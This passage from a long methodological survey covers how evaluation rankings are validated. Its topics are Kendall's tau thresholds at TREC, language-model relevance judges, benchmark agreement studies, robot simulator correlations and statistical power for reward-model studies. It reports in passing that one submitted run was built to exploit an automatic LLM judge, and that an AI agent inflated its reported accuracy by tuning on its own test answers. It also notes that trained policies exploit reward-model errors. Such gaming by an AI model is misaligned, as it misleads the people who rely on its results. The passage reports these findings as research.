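The 2001 paper turned these findings into a rule of thumb. If changing the assessor typically leaves tau at about 0.94, another change to the procedure that keeps tau above 0.9 affects the ranking little more than the disagreement between assessors that the field already accepts. This was a convention by 2004, when *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) described rankings with a tau above 0.9 as equivalent and those with a tau below 0.8 as noticeably different.

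This reasoning does not show that either ranking is correct, since two assessors could share a mistake. It also does not show that the best systems keep their places. Buckley and Voorhees state that tau "depends on the set of runs being compared", so they consider tau values comparable only when computed on the same runs.

Their own results illustrate the problem. They ranked the runs in three TREC collections by mean average precision and by three other measures:

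- R-precision is the share of relevant documents among the first R results, where R is the number of relevant documents for the topic.
- Bpref-10 counts how often documents judged irrelevant appear above relevant ones, and ignores unjudged documents.
- Precision at 10 is the share of relevant documents among the first ten results.

The table shows each measure's tau with mean average precision.

| Measure | TREC-8 (124 runs) | TREC-10 (77 runs) | TREC-12 (73 runs) |
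|---|---|---|---|
| Bpref-10 | 0.934 | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| R-precision | 0.916 | 0.851 | 0.899 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.813 | 0.729 | 0.721 |

Under the 0.9 rule, R-precision and mean average precision are equivalent on TREC-8 but not on the other two collections, even though both measures are defined the same way on all three. R-precision's 0.899 on TREC-12 falls just below the threshold, yet Buckley and Voorhees count a lower value, 0.895 for bpref-10, as meeting it.

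Noise probably explains part of the drop on TREC-10. Being 95 percent confident that one run beats another requires a gap in mean average precision of 16.6 percent of the best run's score on TREC-10, compared with 9.7 percent on TREC-8, although both collections have 50 topics.

### Why one threshold does not fit every set of systems

Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, showed that tau depends on the range of scores among the systems. This is the ranking version of the range restriction described earlier. They concluded that decisions based on thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed.

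A simple model shows the size of the effect. It assumes that the systems' true scores and the errors in each set of judgments are normally distributed, and that the errors in the two sets are independent. It starts with a group of systems whose two rankings have a tau of 0.90, then changes only the spread of the systems' true scores.

| Spread of the systems' true scores | Expected tau between the two rankings |
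|---|---|
| Twice as wide | 0.95 |
| Original | 0.90 |
| Half as wide | 0.80 |
| A quarter as wide | 0.63 |

The judgments are equally good in all four rows, but halving the spread moves the result from "equivalent" to the edge of "noticeably different". Including a few very weak systems raises tau, so some researchers remove the weakest runs before they compute it.

A high tau can also hide disagreement about the best systems. Yilmaz and colleagues give a second example from TREC-8, in which assessors judge only the top six documents from each run. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.898 with the full ranking, just below the threshold. Tau was 0.909 among the ten worst systems but 0.156 among the ten best, where 19 of the 45 pairs were in the wrong order, so the ranking was of little use for finding the best system.

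The more systems a ranking contains, the more errors it can have at the top and still get a high tau. With 43 or more systems, a ranking could reverse the order of the best ten and still have a tau of at least 0.9 if it ordered the rest correctly. AP correlation penalises errors at the top more heavily, but it would still need its own threshold, which would also depend on how similar the systems are.

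Carterette (2009), in *On Rank Correlation and the Distance between Rankings*, criticises tau for treating systems as independent. Many runs are variants of one another, so their scores rise and fall together from topic to topic. He argues that these correlations practically guarantee a positive and significant tau, even if the two ways of measuring are unrelated.

Related systems can raise tau. For example, if 60 runs come from two families of 30 and one family is clearly better, two evaluation methods might both detect that difference but order the runs within each family at random. They would agree on all 900 pairs that mix the families and on about half of the other 870, so tau would average 0.51. Under a standard test that assumes 60 independent systems, this would be overwhelming evidence of agreement, although the methods agree only on which family is better.

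Kendall's tau treats every reversed pair alike, even though the same gap in scores can be strong evidence of a difference for one pair of systems and weak evidence for another. Carterette's alternative is a distance between rankings that accounts for how the systems' scores vary together across topics. Its probabilistic interpretation lets researchers test whether two rankings differ by more than chance.

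Suppose two runs differ by 0.02 in mean average precision over 50 topics, and each run's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across topics. The gap is 2.2 standard errors if the runs are close variants whose scores correlate at 0.95, but only 0.6 if they are less alike and correlate at 0.3. A reversal of the close variants suggests that the evaluation methods really differ, while a reversal of the less similar runs could easily be noise. This method needs every system's score on every topic, and many published studies give only averages.

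Researchers usually compute tau between two observed rankings, but they want to know how close a ranking is to the true one, which the systems' true mean scores would give. In *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation...*, Urbano and Marrero (2016) propose ways to estimate the tau between a ranking and this true one, and the corresponding AP correlation, from a single test collection, with particular attention to small sets of topics.

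Reporting has improved in some work. Chen and Sakai print a 95 percent interval beside each tau in their comparison of search metrics, which uses 38 runs from one collection and 39 from another. Readers can see from an interval that a tau just above 0.9 may be indistinguishable from one just below it, although the interval does not correct for related systems or a wide range of scores.

### Can a language model replace the assessor?

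Researchers tried to rank retrieval systems without human assessors before large language models existed. In *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001) picked documents at random from those that many runs had retrieved and treated them as relevant. The resulting rankings correlated fairly well with the official ones, but they placed the most effective runs as average or poor. Later researchers explained that the method favors systems that resemble one another. The best systems find relevant documents that few others find, and the method usually counted those documents as irrelevant.

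Language models read the documents, so they are much more plausible judges. The largest test at TREC is *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024). It used 77 runs from 19 teams in a 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for documents and then writes an answer from them. The researchers compared NIST's manual judgments with fully automatic ones from the tool UMBRELA and with two procedures that combined people and the model. The rankings from automatic and manual judgments correlated with a tau close to 0.9 for NDCG over the first 20 results. Adding people to the automatic process did not bring the ranking closer to the manual one. The researchers concluded that automatic judgments can replace manual ones for measuring runs' overall effectiveness.

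Clarke and Dietz (2024) dispute this conclusion in *LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They question whether the correlation is high enough for a collection that future researchers will use to measure improvements, because that requires ordering the best systems correctly. The arithmetic supports their concern. With 77 runs there are 2,926 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 leaves about 146 in the wrong order. If a judge reversed the ten best runs and ordered every other pair correctly, tau would still be 0.97.

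Their second objection is circularity. Many search systems now use a language model to rank documents, and a judge built on a similar model may tend to rate the same documents highly. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* found that language-model judges were significantly biased towards rankers based on language models and had trouble detecting small differences between systems. In the extreme case, if a developer used the judging model itself to rank documents, the system would score almost perfectly whatever its real quality, and a better system would lose points wherever its results differed from the judge's.

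Clarke and Dietz also submitted a run designed to exploit the automatic evaluation, and showed that such a run can get an artificially high score. This kind of manipulation barely changes tau. If a run rose from 20th place to first out of 77 and the other runs kept their order, 19 pairs would be reversed and tau would still be 0.987. A high tau on systems that weren't designed to exploit the evaluation therefore gives little assurance that it will rank systems fairly when some of them are.

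Replacing one human assessor with another doesn't raise this problem in the same form, because assessors' individual preferences are less likely to favor a particular group of systems. Voorhees writes that for test collections in general, "bias is much worse than incompleteness", and prefers a small, fair set of judgments to a large one that may be biased.

Human judgments also have limits when ranking the best systems. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, with two new annotators for every topic. Again, agreement between annotators was low and the system rankings were stable. The paper then scored the annotators as if they were search systems on the same collection, and found that the collection could no longer meaningfully discriminate between state-of-the-art systems. So if a language model and an assessor disagree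 about the order of the best runs, the model is not necessarily wrong. The fair comparison is between the model's tau and the tau a second human assessor would get on the same top runs.

On this evidence, language models can separate strong systems from weak ones in a large and varied set. The evidence is much weaker for choosing among the best systems, and weakest for systems that use the judging model or that developers have tuned against it. In those cases, a study needs human judgments on at least the leading systems.

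### What carries over to ten models

A tau of 0.9 means something very different in a small study. The next table shows how many pairs two rankings can order differently before tau falls below 0.9.

| Systems | Pairs | Most reversed pairs with tau of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 2 |
| 17 | 136 | 6 |
| 33 | 528 | 26 |
| 77 | 2,926 | 146 |
| 124 | 7,626 | 381 |

With six models, only identical rankings meet the threshold. With ten, two pairs can be reversed, but a third lowers tau to 0.87, which is too low. Even judgments as consistent as those from TREC-4 would sometimes miss the threshold. If we drew ten of the 33 TREC-4 runs at random, changing the assessor would reverse 1.4 of the 45 pairs on average. If reversals were independent, three or more pairs would be reversed about one time in six.

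Confidence intervals are also much wider with fewer systems. By Bonett and Wright's formula, a tau of 0.75 has an interval of 0.64 to 0.83 with 38 systems and 0.42 to 0.91 with ten. A study of ten models that found a tau of 0.75 could therefore rule out neither "equivalent" nor "noticeably different" rankings.

TREC's advantage in numbers is smaller than it looks, though, because the 73 runs from TREC-12 came from 16 groups. If runs from the same group were as similar as the related models in the earlier example, with an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the 73 runs would carry about as much information as 23 independent ones.

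Voorhees's method applies to studies of reward models better than her threshold does. She first measured how much the ranking changed when one acceptable set of judgments replaced another, and used that as a standard for other changes. Researchers studying reward models can do the same by measuring the outcome a second time, with new votes, judges or training runs, and computing tau between the two rankings of policies.

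Frick and colleagues' nine policies show what such a standard might look like. Their Arena Scores have a reliability of about 0.92 with respect to votes. If scores are normally distributed, the rankings from two rounds of voting would have an expected tau of only about 0.74. A benchmark that measured the policies' true quality without error would have an expected tau of about 0.82 with the Arena ranking, because only one of the two rankings would contain noise. Noise between training runs would lower both figures. The benchmark's accuracy on human preferences has a tau of 0.53 with the Arena Scores, well below 0.82, but even a perfect benchmark would usually have fallen short of a 0.9 threshold.

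## How do machine-learning studies test their benchmarks in practice?

Machine-learning studies that test benchmarks rarely report an interval that treats their models as a sample. The examples below cover agreement between language-model benchmarks, small pretraining experiments used to predict large ones, and robot simulators. They are not a random sample of the literature, so they cannot show how common a practice is.

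### Agreement between language-model benchmarks

Some meta-evaluations have no downstream outcome and test only whether benchmarks agree with one another. Qian and colleagues ranked 11 language models on 15 benchmarks, five in each of three subject areas. For each benchmark, they averaged Kendall's tau with the other four in its area. The averages range from 0.52 to 0.79, and Qian and colleagues call anything above 0.7 high consistency. Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least ten models, which this study does, but with 11 models a tau of 0.75 between two benchmarks has an interval of 0.45 to 0.90, which includes both moderate and high consistency.

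The mix of model sizes also makes it easier for benchmarks to agree. Three of the models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, four have 7 or 8 billion, and four have 32 billion or more, so 40 of the 55 pairs of models combine different size classes. If two benchmarks both ranked larger size classes higher but ordered the models within each class at random, their tau would average 40/55, or 0.73. The real rankings follow size less strictly, since an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has the second-highest average score. But a tau of 0.75 over these models is weak evidence that two benchmarks would agree about models of similar size.

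*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement remains and how widely developers report them for capable models. The scores come from developers' technical reports on 117 models, but a benchmark needs results from only three models to qualify. HumanEval, a programming test, has results from four models and gets a perfect 1 on one measure of separation because the scores in all six pairs of models differ by more than 2 percent of the observed range.

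The researchers varied that 2 percent threshold and found that the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (rho of at least 0.958 with the original). This check does not show how the ranking would change with other models. Developers choose which scores to publish, so the models with published scores may not be typical. The researchers name selective reporting as a problem.

### Twenty-one judges and three benchmarks

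Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with expert preferences, 350 items from JudgeBench with objectively correct answers, and 2,981 pairs of chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench. They ranked the judges on each benchmark by Cohen's kappa, and eleven judges shifted by at least four places between two of the benchmarks. (The paper's discussion gives ten, but its results section and table of scores give eleven.) Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench.

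One study concludes that judge rankings do not transfer between benchmarks, but its scores suggest that the rankings differ mostly between MT-Bench and the other two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Spearman's rho is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, and 0.51 between MT-Bench and each of them. Williams's test gives a p-value of about 0.003 for the difference between JudgeBench's two correlations, but it treats the judges as independent, and many share a developer.

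Noise probably explains some of the changes in the judges' rankings between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, judges with adjacent ranks differ by less than 0.7 percentage points of kappa on average, while each kappa has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. But Llama's fall is too large for noise to explain. It ranks just above Kimi K2.5 on MT-Bench, but its kappa on JudgeBench is 0.28, compared with 0.72 for Kimi.

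The number of judges that shift between rankings should also be compared with the number expected by chance. If two rankings of 21 judges were unrelated, about 15 judges would shift by at least four places. Nine judges shift that far between MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues wrote down seven hypotheses before they tested the newest models, and report that three failed. That makes the remaining results more credible. However, their hypothesis about rankings was only that at least one judge would move by three or more places, which was almost certain because so many judges were close together.

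### Familiar models and held-out models

A benchmark that researchers have adjusted to fit one set of models may fail on others. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking AI agents to write short benchmarks that reproduce the rankings of two expensive ones, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work). Each agent had up to 16 hours and could see the results of seven models. The researchers then collected new answers from those seven models and from three that the agent had never seen.

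Across ten results, from five agents and two reference benchmarks, the benchmarks that the agents wrote correctly ordered an average of 56 percent of the pairs of familiar models and 51 percent of the pairs that included a held-out model. Most of these benchmarks therefore ordered even the familiar models little better than chance. In five of the ten results, accuracy was higher on the held-out pairs. The most extreme result came from the benchmark that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote for SWE-bench Verified, which correctly ordered 70 percent of the familiar pairs but only 14 percent of the held-out pairs.

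The held-out test is also small. Its 24 possible pairs all include at least one of the same three models, and each of those models appears in nine pairs, so one badly placed model can change the accuracy a great deal. The results table has no confidence intervals.

Collecting fresh answers also guarded against overfitting. While building its benchmark for SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 tuned its scoring rules on the same answers it used to measure accuracy. Its reported accuracy on familiar pairs rose from 65 to 75 percent during this process, but the submitted benchmark scored 55 percent with fresh answers.

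Qian and colleagues ran a less demanding check. They shortened their benchmarks to 35 percent of the questions and tested the shortened versions on three models they had not used to select those questions. The three models' ranks among 14 changed by one place on average. But all three are base versions from a model family already in the study, and the smallest was so weak that it came last on both the full and the shortened benchmarks.

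### Two ways to handle a small sample

Hakimov and colleagues tested nine models on their dialogue games but compared only five of them with other leaderboards, and they call the resulting tau values descriptive. Another reason for caution is that they ran each language once, with random sampling and no fixed seed. The models ranked third to fifth in English scored 68.2, 65.6 and 64.8, so a second run could easily reorder them and change the tau values.

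Dementaviciute and colleagues planned how many models and test items to use when comparing persuasion tests. They first ran each test on five models with 20 items, estimated the variance between models and between items, and calculated how many items would give a reliability of 0.90. In the full study, eight of the nine tests had a reliability of at least 0.82. Correcting for noise raised the tests' average rank correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29, so noise explains little of the weak agreement.

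They also report an interval of 0.00 to 0.50 for the average correlation, accounting for the choice of models. This interval excludes strong average agreement between these tests but not moderate agreement. To find an explanation, they tried 18 ways of grouping the tests and adjusted the p-values for all 18. No grouping remained significant, and they describe the patterns as indicative.

### DataDecide: choosing training data with small models

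Developers can choose training data for a large model by first training small models on each candidate dataset. They usually can't check whether they chose correctly, because they train only one large model. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained both small and large models on every candidate. They used 25 data recipes (collections of text with particular sources and filters), 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. The outcome for each recipe is the accuracy of its 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and the three seeds.

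The researchers then ranked the recipes using small models and calculated the share of recipe pairs that had the same order at 1 billion parameters. The share was about 80 percent with 150-million-parameter models, which take roughly 2 percent of the compute of the large ones. None of the eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several model sizes led to better decisions for the same compute.

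This design gives many controlled data points because only the data and the seed vary between models of the same size. Public models differ in data, size, architecture and training method all at once, so a comparison between two of them cannot isolate one cause. *DataDecide* also provides a prediction and an outcome for every recipe, including those a developer would have rejected. Researchers can test any new prediction method on the same outcomes without retraining the large models, as Heineman and colleagues did in their study of benchmark noise.

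The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, but the sample size is still 25. A pairwise accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.60, and Bonett and Wright's formula gives the accuracy a 95 percent confidence interval of 69 to 88 percent. With nine recipes, the interval would be 56 to 93 percent. Even the narrower interval is too narrow for new recipes, because most of the 25 are variants or mixtures of three collections.

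The three seeds help separate noise from real differences. For some recipes, accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks. Magnusson and colleagues completed all three runs only at the largest size, and stopped the second and third runs early for smaller models to save compute. They also report the standard deviation of decision accuracy over three attempts with different seeds. This measures how much decision accuracy varies with the seed of a small training run, but not how much it depends on the choice of recipes.

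Results varied widely between tasks. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a science test, with far less compute than on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no smaller model predicted the ranking much better than chance, though partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves did. On two programming benchmarks, scoring the probability of the correct answer raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80 percent. The researchers chose among several such scores using the same 25 recipes, so the best one may do less well on other recipes.

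### Robot simulators and the mean maximum rank violation

A robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Testing one in the real world takes a robot and someone to reset the scene, so researchers also test policies in simulation. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) reports that Kadian and colleagues introduced a coefficient in 2020 that measures how well results in simulation correlate with results in reality.

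*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) presented a simulator called SIMPLER, along with a measure called the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). With K policies and real success rates Rᵢ,

MMRV = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|,

where the maximum covers only the policies j that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to policy i. If there are none, the term is 0. With several tasks, MMRV is the average over tasks.

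Suppose four policies succeed in 80, 60, 55 and 20 percent of real trials. If a simulator reverses only the best two, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.10. If it reverses only the middle two, MMRV is 0.025. Kendall's tau is 0.67 in both cases, even though the first mistake reverses policies 20 percentage points apart and the second reverses policies 5 points apart. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports MMRV alongside Pearson's r because r can be unstable when the policies have similar success rates.

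MMRV also limits the regret from choosing the policy with the highest simulator score. Viola proves that on a single task this regret is at most K times MMRV, or half that if no other policy ties for the highest score. The limit is halved because, when the chosen policy is not the best, its term and the best policy's term in the MMRV sum are each at least as large as the regret. In the first example, the limit is 4 × 0.10/2 = 0.20, which equals the actual regret.

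An MMRV of 0 means the simulator makes no ranking errors, but with few policies this can easily happen by chance. Three policies have six possible orders, so a random order gets an MMRV of 0 one time in six. *DREAM* (2026) reports an MMRV of 0.000 on two tasks with three policies, and correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. With three data points, Pearson's r must reach 0.997 to be significant. These correlations have p-values of 0.13 and 0.09, and Fisher's confidence interval is undefined because its standard error divides by √(3 − 3).

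### How many policies and how many real trials?

Viola collected 52 comparisons between simulated and real results from eleven papers published between 2024 and 2026. Each comparison covers two to eight policies, with a median of five. Twenty-eight of the reported correlations concern a single task, so each has one data point per policy. Of these 28 correlations, 16 are for simulators that the papers propose and 12 are for baselines. Ten are significant at the two-sided 5 percent level, all of them for proposed simulators. However, the baseline correlations use only three to six policies, so a low correlation does not show that a baseline is useless.

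SIMPLER tested six policies on one robot, with 27 to 75 planned real trials per policy and task, and three policies on another, with 24 trials. Operators stopped one policy's drawer test after two trials because it might have damaged the robot. Across the first robot's tasks, results from SIMPLER's best-matched scenes have a correlation of 0.94 with the real results. AutoEval later ran 50 real trials per task with six policies, and in Viola's calculation, SIMPLER's correlation with those results is only 0.45 over four tasks. This shows that a high correlation in one small study may not carry over to another. Both results could still be correct, because the studies used different tasks and policies.

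Some 2026 studies use more policies or more trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a world model, a neural network that predicts video of what happens when a robot acts. It compared predicted and real success rates for six policies, with 90 sessions each, and found a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. Fisher's interval for the correlation is 0.85 to 1.00. By Viola's limit, choosing the policy that the world model ranks highest would lose at most about one percentage point of measured success. But with 90 sessions, a success rate can have a standard error of up to 5 points, so the real order of policies with similar success rates is uncertain. The world model also received each session's action sequence. If those actions came from the real runs, the predicted and real success rates share some of the same random variation.

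*RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies' results in a world model with their results on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real robot tests. It reports a correlation of 0.989, with a Fisher interval of 0.94 to 1.00. This is strong evidence that the two sets of results are related, but the figure is the highest of four correlations in the paper, one for each combination of two AI judges and two scoring methods. The other three are 0.944, 0.901 and 0.876. The correlation rose with the number of simulated trials, as the attenuation formula predicts.

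Other studies enlarge the sample by counting each combination of policy and task as a data point. *H2RBench* (2026) correlates 16 combinations from four training methods. For the methods trained only on robot demonstrations, the correlation is 0.971. Its confidence interval is 0.92 to 0.99 if the combinations are independent, but 0.15 to 1.00 if they carry only as much information as four independent data points. *WorldComposer* (2026) gets a correlation of 0.91 by pooling four policies over three tasks and several levels of difficulty. Pooling can also produce a high correlation when a simulator's scores reflect which tasks are hard, even if they don't show which policies are better.

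The number of real trials limits what any simulator study can show. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used 20 starting positions per task. With one trial from each, a success rate of 50 percent has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The positions also came from the range used to train the simulator, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

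### Comparing the three areas

The table covers the studies with the clearest designs. "Repeats" means training seeds, repeated evaluations or real trials, depending on the study.

| Study | Models compared | Repeats per model | Outcome or reference | Measure | Interval with the main result | How the models were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 11, plus 3 held out | 1 | Four other benchmarks in the same area | Kendall's tau | None over models | Four families with a range of sizes |
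| Zhu, Wang and colleagues | 117 in all, at least 3 per benchmark | Published scores | None | Combined index | None over models | By which scores developers published |
| Norman and colleagues | 21 judges | 1 for agreement, 3–5 for consistency | Labels on three benchmarks | Cohen's kappa, shifts in rank | None | Mix of providers; hypotheses written before the newest models' runs |
| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues | 7 familiar, 3 held out | 1 fresh set of answers | Two expensive benchmarks | Pairwise accuracy, rho | None | Held-out models set aside before construction |
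| Hakimov and colleagues | 5 | 1 | Four other leaderboards | Kendall's tau | None; called descriptive | Five frontier models of the nine tested |
| Dementaviciute and colleagues | 15 | 1, with a fifth of items repeated | Nine persuasion tests compared with one another | Spearman's rho | 0.00 to 0.50, over models | Number planned for power |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 data recipes | 3 seeds | Ten benchmarks at the largest size | Pairwise accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | All recipes trained at every size |
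| *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* | 6 and 3 policies | 24–75 real trials per task | Real success on four tasks per robot | Pearson's r, MMRV | None | Existing policies |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies | 90 real sessions | Real success rate | Pearson's r, MMRV | None in the main text | From a public leaderboard |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 policies | Leaderboard results | Real leaderboard | Pearson's r, rho | None in the main text | From a public leaderboard |

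Studies that compare benchmark scores with other benchmark scores only have to run a model to add it to the sample, and most here use between 10 and 21 models. Robot studies need physical trials for each extra policy, and none here tests more than eight. Malik and colleagues' best-of-N and PPO experiments showed the same contrast. *DataDecide* is the exception, with a sample of 25 even though it took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours. Its researchers built the models as a shared resource, so many studies can use the same outcomes.

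Confidence intervals are missing from cheap studies as well as expensive ones. Cost does not explain the omission, because an approximate interval can be calculated from just the correlation and the sample size. The omission matters more in the robot studies, where a correlation above 0.9 from four or five policies can be compatible with almost no relationship.

Whether a study needs multiple training seeds depends on its claim. Dementaviciute and colleagues compare finished models, so they need repeated evaluations but no new training. Magnusson and colleagues make claims about recipes that a developer will use again, so they have to account for variation between training runs. A robot study that recommends a training method after training only one policy per method also needs more seeds, however many trials it runs.

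Published scores can partly make up for a missing interval. Norman and colleagues print every judge's kappa on all three benchmarks, so readers can see that two of the benchmarks largely agree. This is less common in robotics, where most of the 52 comparisons that Viola collected come without the underlying tables of real and simulated results. Readers therefore cannot check whether one policy or one easy task accounts for the correlation.

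## How should a study be planned when each outcome is expensive?

Each PPO run in the RewardBench 2 study took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Thirty runs would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, and a correlation of 0.6 from those runs would still have a 95 percent interval from 0.31 to 0.79. Halving the standard error on Fisher's z scale would take 111 runs, or about 85,000 GPU-hours. The whole RewardBench 2 study used 55,000 GPU-hours, including the training of 125 reward models.

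The other steps need far less compute. Benchmarking a reward model takes minutes, so a team can benchmark every candidate before deciding which ones to use for PPO. Training a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes 64 GPU-hours per epoch. Even if the team has to train its own reward models for one epoch, adding a model takes only 8 percent more compute than repeating a PPO run with another seed. Using more models rather than more seeds therefore keeps most of the advantage it had in the earlier 24-run calculation.

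### Simulating the study before running it

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend estimating power by simulation, which took them only minutes on a laptop. Their examples compare pairs of language systems, but the method also works for correlations:

1. State the claim and choose the test, for example that the benchmark correlates positively with PPO results, tested at the two-sided 5 percent level.
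2. Assume a true correlation, an amount of noise in each measurement, and a degree of similarity within families.
3. Generate artificial scores for the planned number of models, seeds and tasks.
4. Apply the planned test to them.
5. Repeat several thousand times and count the significant results in the expected direction. Their share is the power.
6. Repeat with a true correlation of zero. If clearly more than 5 percent of results are significant, change the test.
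7. Vary the design and the assumptions.

Suppose a team plans one PPO run for each of 20 reward models, in five families of four. It assumes a true correlation of 0.7, a reliability of 0.7 for a single run, no noise in the benchmark, and an intraclass correlation of 0.4 within families. The simulation then draws a benchmark score B, a true outcome Q and a measured outcome Y for each model:

- B = √0.4·F + √0.6·U
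- Q = 0.7B + √0.51·(√0.4·G + √0.6·V)
- Y = Q + √0.43·E

All the letters on the right except B and Q are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. F and G are drawn once per family, and U, V and E once per model. This version suits a claim about the tasks in the study, but extending the claim to new tasks requires another random term for each combination of model and task.

Approximate formulas provide values for checking the simulation code. If the true correlation were zero, the ordinary test would be significant in about 9 percent of studies, because it treats related models as independent. Raising the significance threshold from a correlation of 0.44 to 0.51 would bring this back to 5 percent. Power would be 95 percent if the outcomes had no noise and the models were unrelated. Noise in the outcomes lowers it to 79 percent. Including model families as well, and using the stricter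 threshold, lowers it to 64 percent.

The next table compares designs under the same assumptions, with the threshold adjusted each time. The power figures are also approximations.

| Design | GPU-hours for PPO | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models in five families, two seeds each | 15,360 | 44% |
| 20 models in five families | 15,360 | 64% |
| 20 models in ten families | 15,360 | 73% |
| 30 models in five families | 23,040 | 77% |
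| 30 models in ten families | 23,040 | 87% |

Drawing the 20 models from ten families instead of five raises power by 9 percentage points without any extra runs. Adding ten models from the original five families raises it by 13 points but takes another 7,680 GPU-hours.

Power depends heavily on the assumed correlation. For 20 models in five families, power is about 33 percent if the true correlation is 0.5 and about 80 percent if it is 0.8. Card and colleagues advise calculating power for a range of plausible values, taken from earlier results or a pilot study. They warn against calculating a study's power afterwards from its own observed result.

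### Best-of-N in place of training

In best-of-N, every reward model can score the same sampled responses, but the scoring can still take a lot of compute if N is large. One study discussed below used 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts, so scoring them all with ten reward models required about 35 million scores.

Best-of-N results do not always predict PPO results. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for both, the two outcomes correlate at 0.85. The correlation drops to 0.18 without the worst reward model, and it is −0.11 among the nine strong models that match the policy. In *Personalized RewardBench*, by contrast, the two outcomes rank six reward models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

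*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a reason they can differ. Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also depend on how far apart the rewards are. If a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, training can be arbitrarily slow, even if the order is perfect. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, a perfectly accurate reward model whose rewards were close together improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did.

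Policies can also learn to exploit a reward model's errors during training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed similarly in best-of-N, but policies trained with PPO on two of them soon got worse.

A strong correlation with a substitute outcome therefore says less about the real one than it seems to. If a benchmark has a correlation of a with the substitute, and the substitute has a correlation of b with the real outcome, the benchmark's correlation with the real outcome can lie anywhere in the range

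ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].

For a = 0.87, the correlation with best-of-N over 113 reward models, and an assumed b of 0.7, the range is 0.26 to 0.96.

### Smaller policies

Smaller policies take less compute to train, but the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, using three seeds each, for 156 runs in total. Each run used two to four GPUs and RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less compute than PPO. The table compares the reward models' rankings for the largest policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with their rankings for the other three. The correlations are calculated from the published results.

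| Smaller policy | Spearman's rho with the Llama 3B ranking | Loss for Llama 3B from using the smaller policy's best reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.78 | None |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.57 | None |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.13 | 41% of the possible gain |

With 13 reward models, the interval around 0.78 runs from 0.33 to 0.94, and the interval around 0.13 runs from −0.46 to 0.64. These intervals are too wide to conclude from the table that policies from the same family are always better substitutes. But one reversal is too large to be seed noise. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward gave OLMo its largest improvement and the other three policies their worst results, leaving the smaller Llama and Qwen policies worse than before training.

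### A reward model in place of people

Collecting human votes on every policy is expensive, so researchers often score policies with a separate reward model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the truth. The reward models under test are called proxies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced this set-up to study what happens when a policy is trained too hard on a proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a proxy to capture fully.

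Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used the set-up in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (ICLR 2025) to test whether accuracy predicts outcomes. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 ordered proxy–gold pairs.

To measure the outcome of a pair, they optimised one policy for the proxy and another for the gold model, and scored both with the gold model. If J is the average gold score, the measure is

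(J_proxy policy − J_starting policy) / (J_gold policy − J_starting policy).

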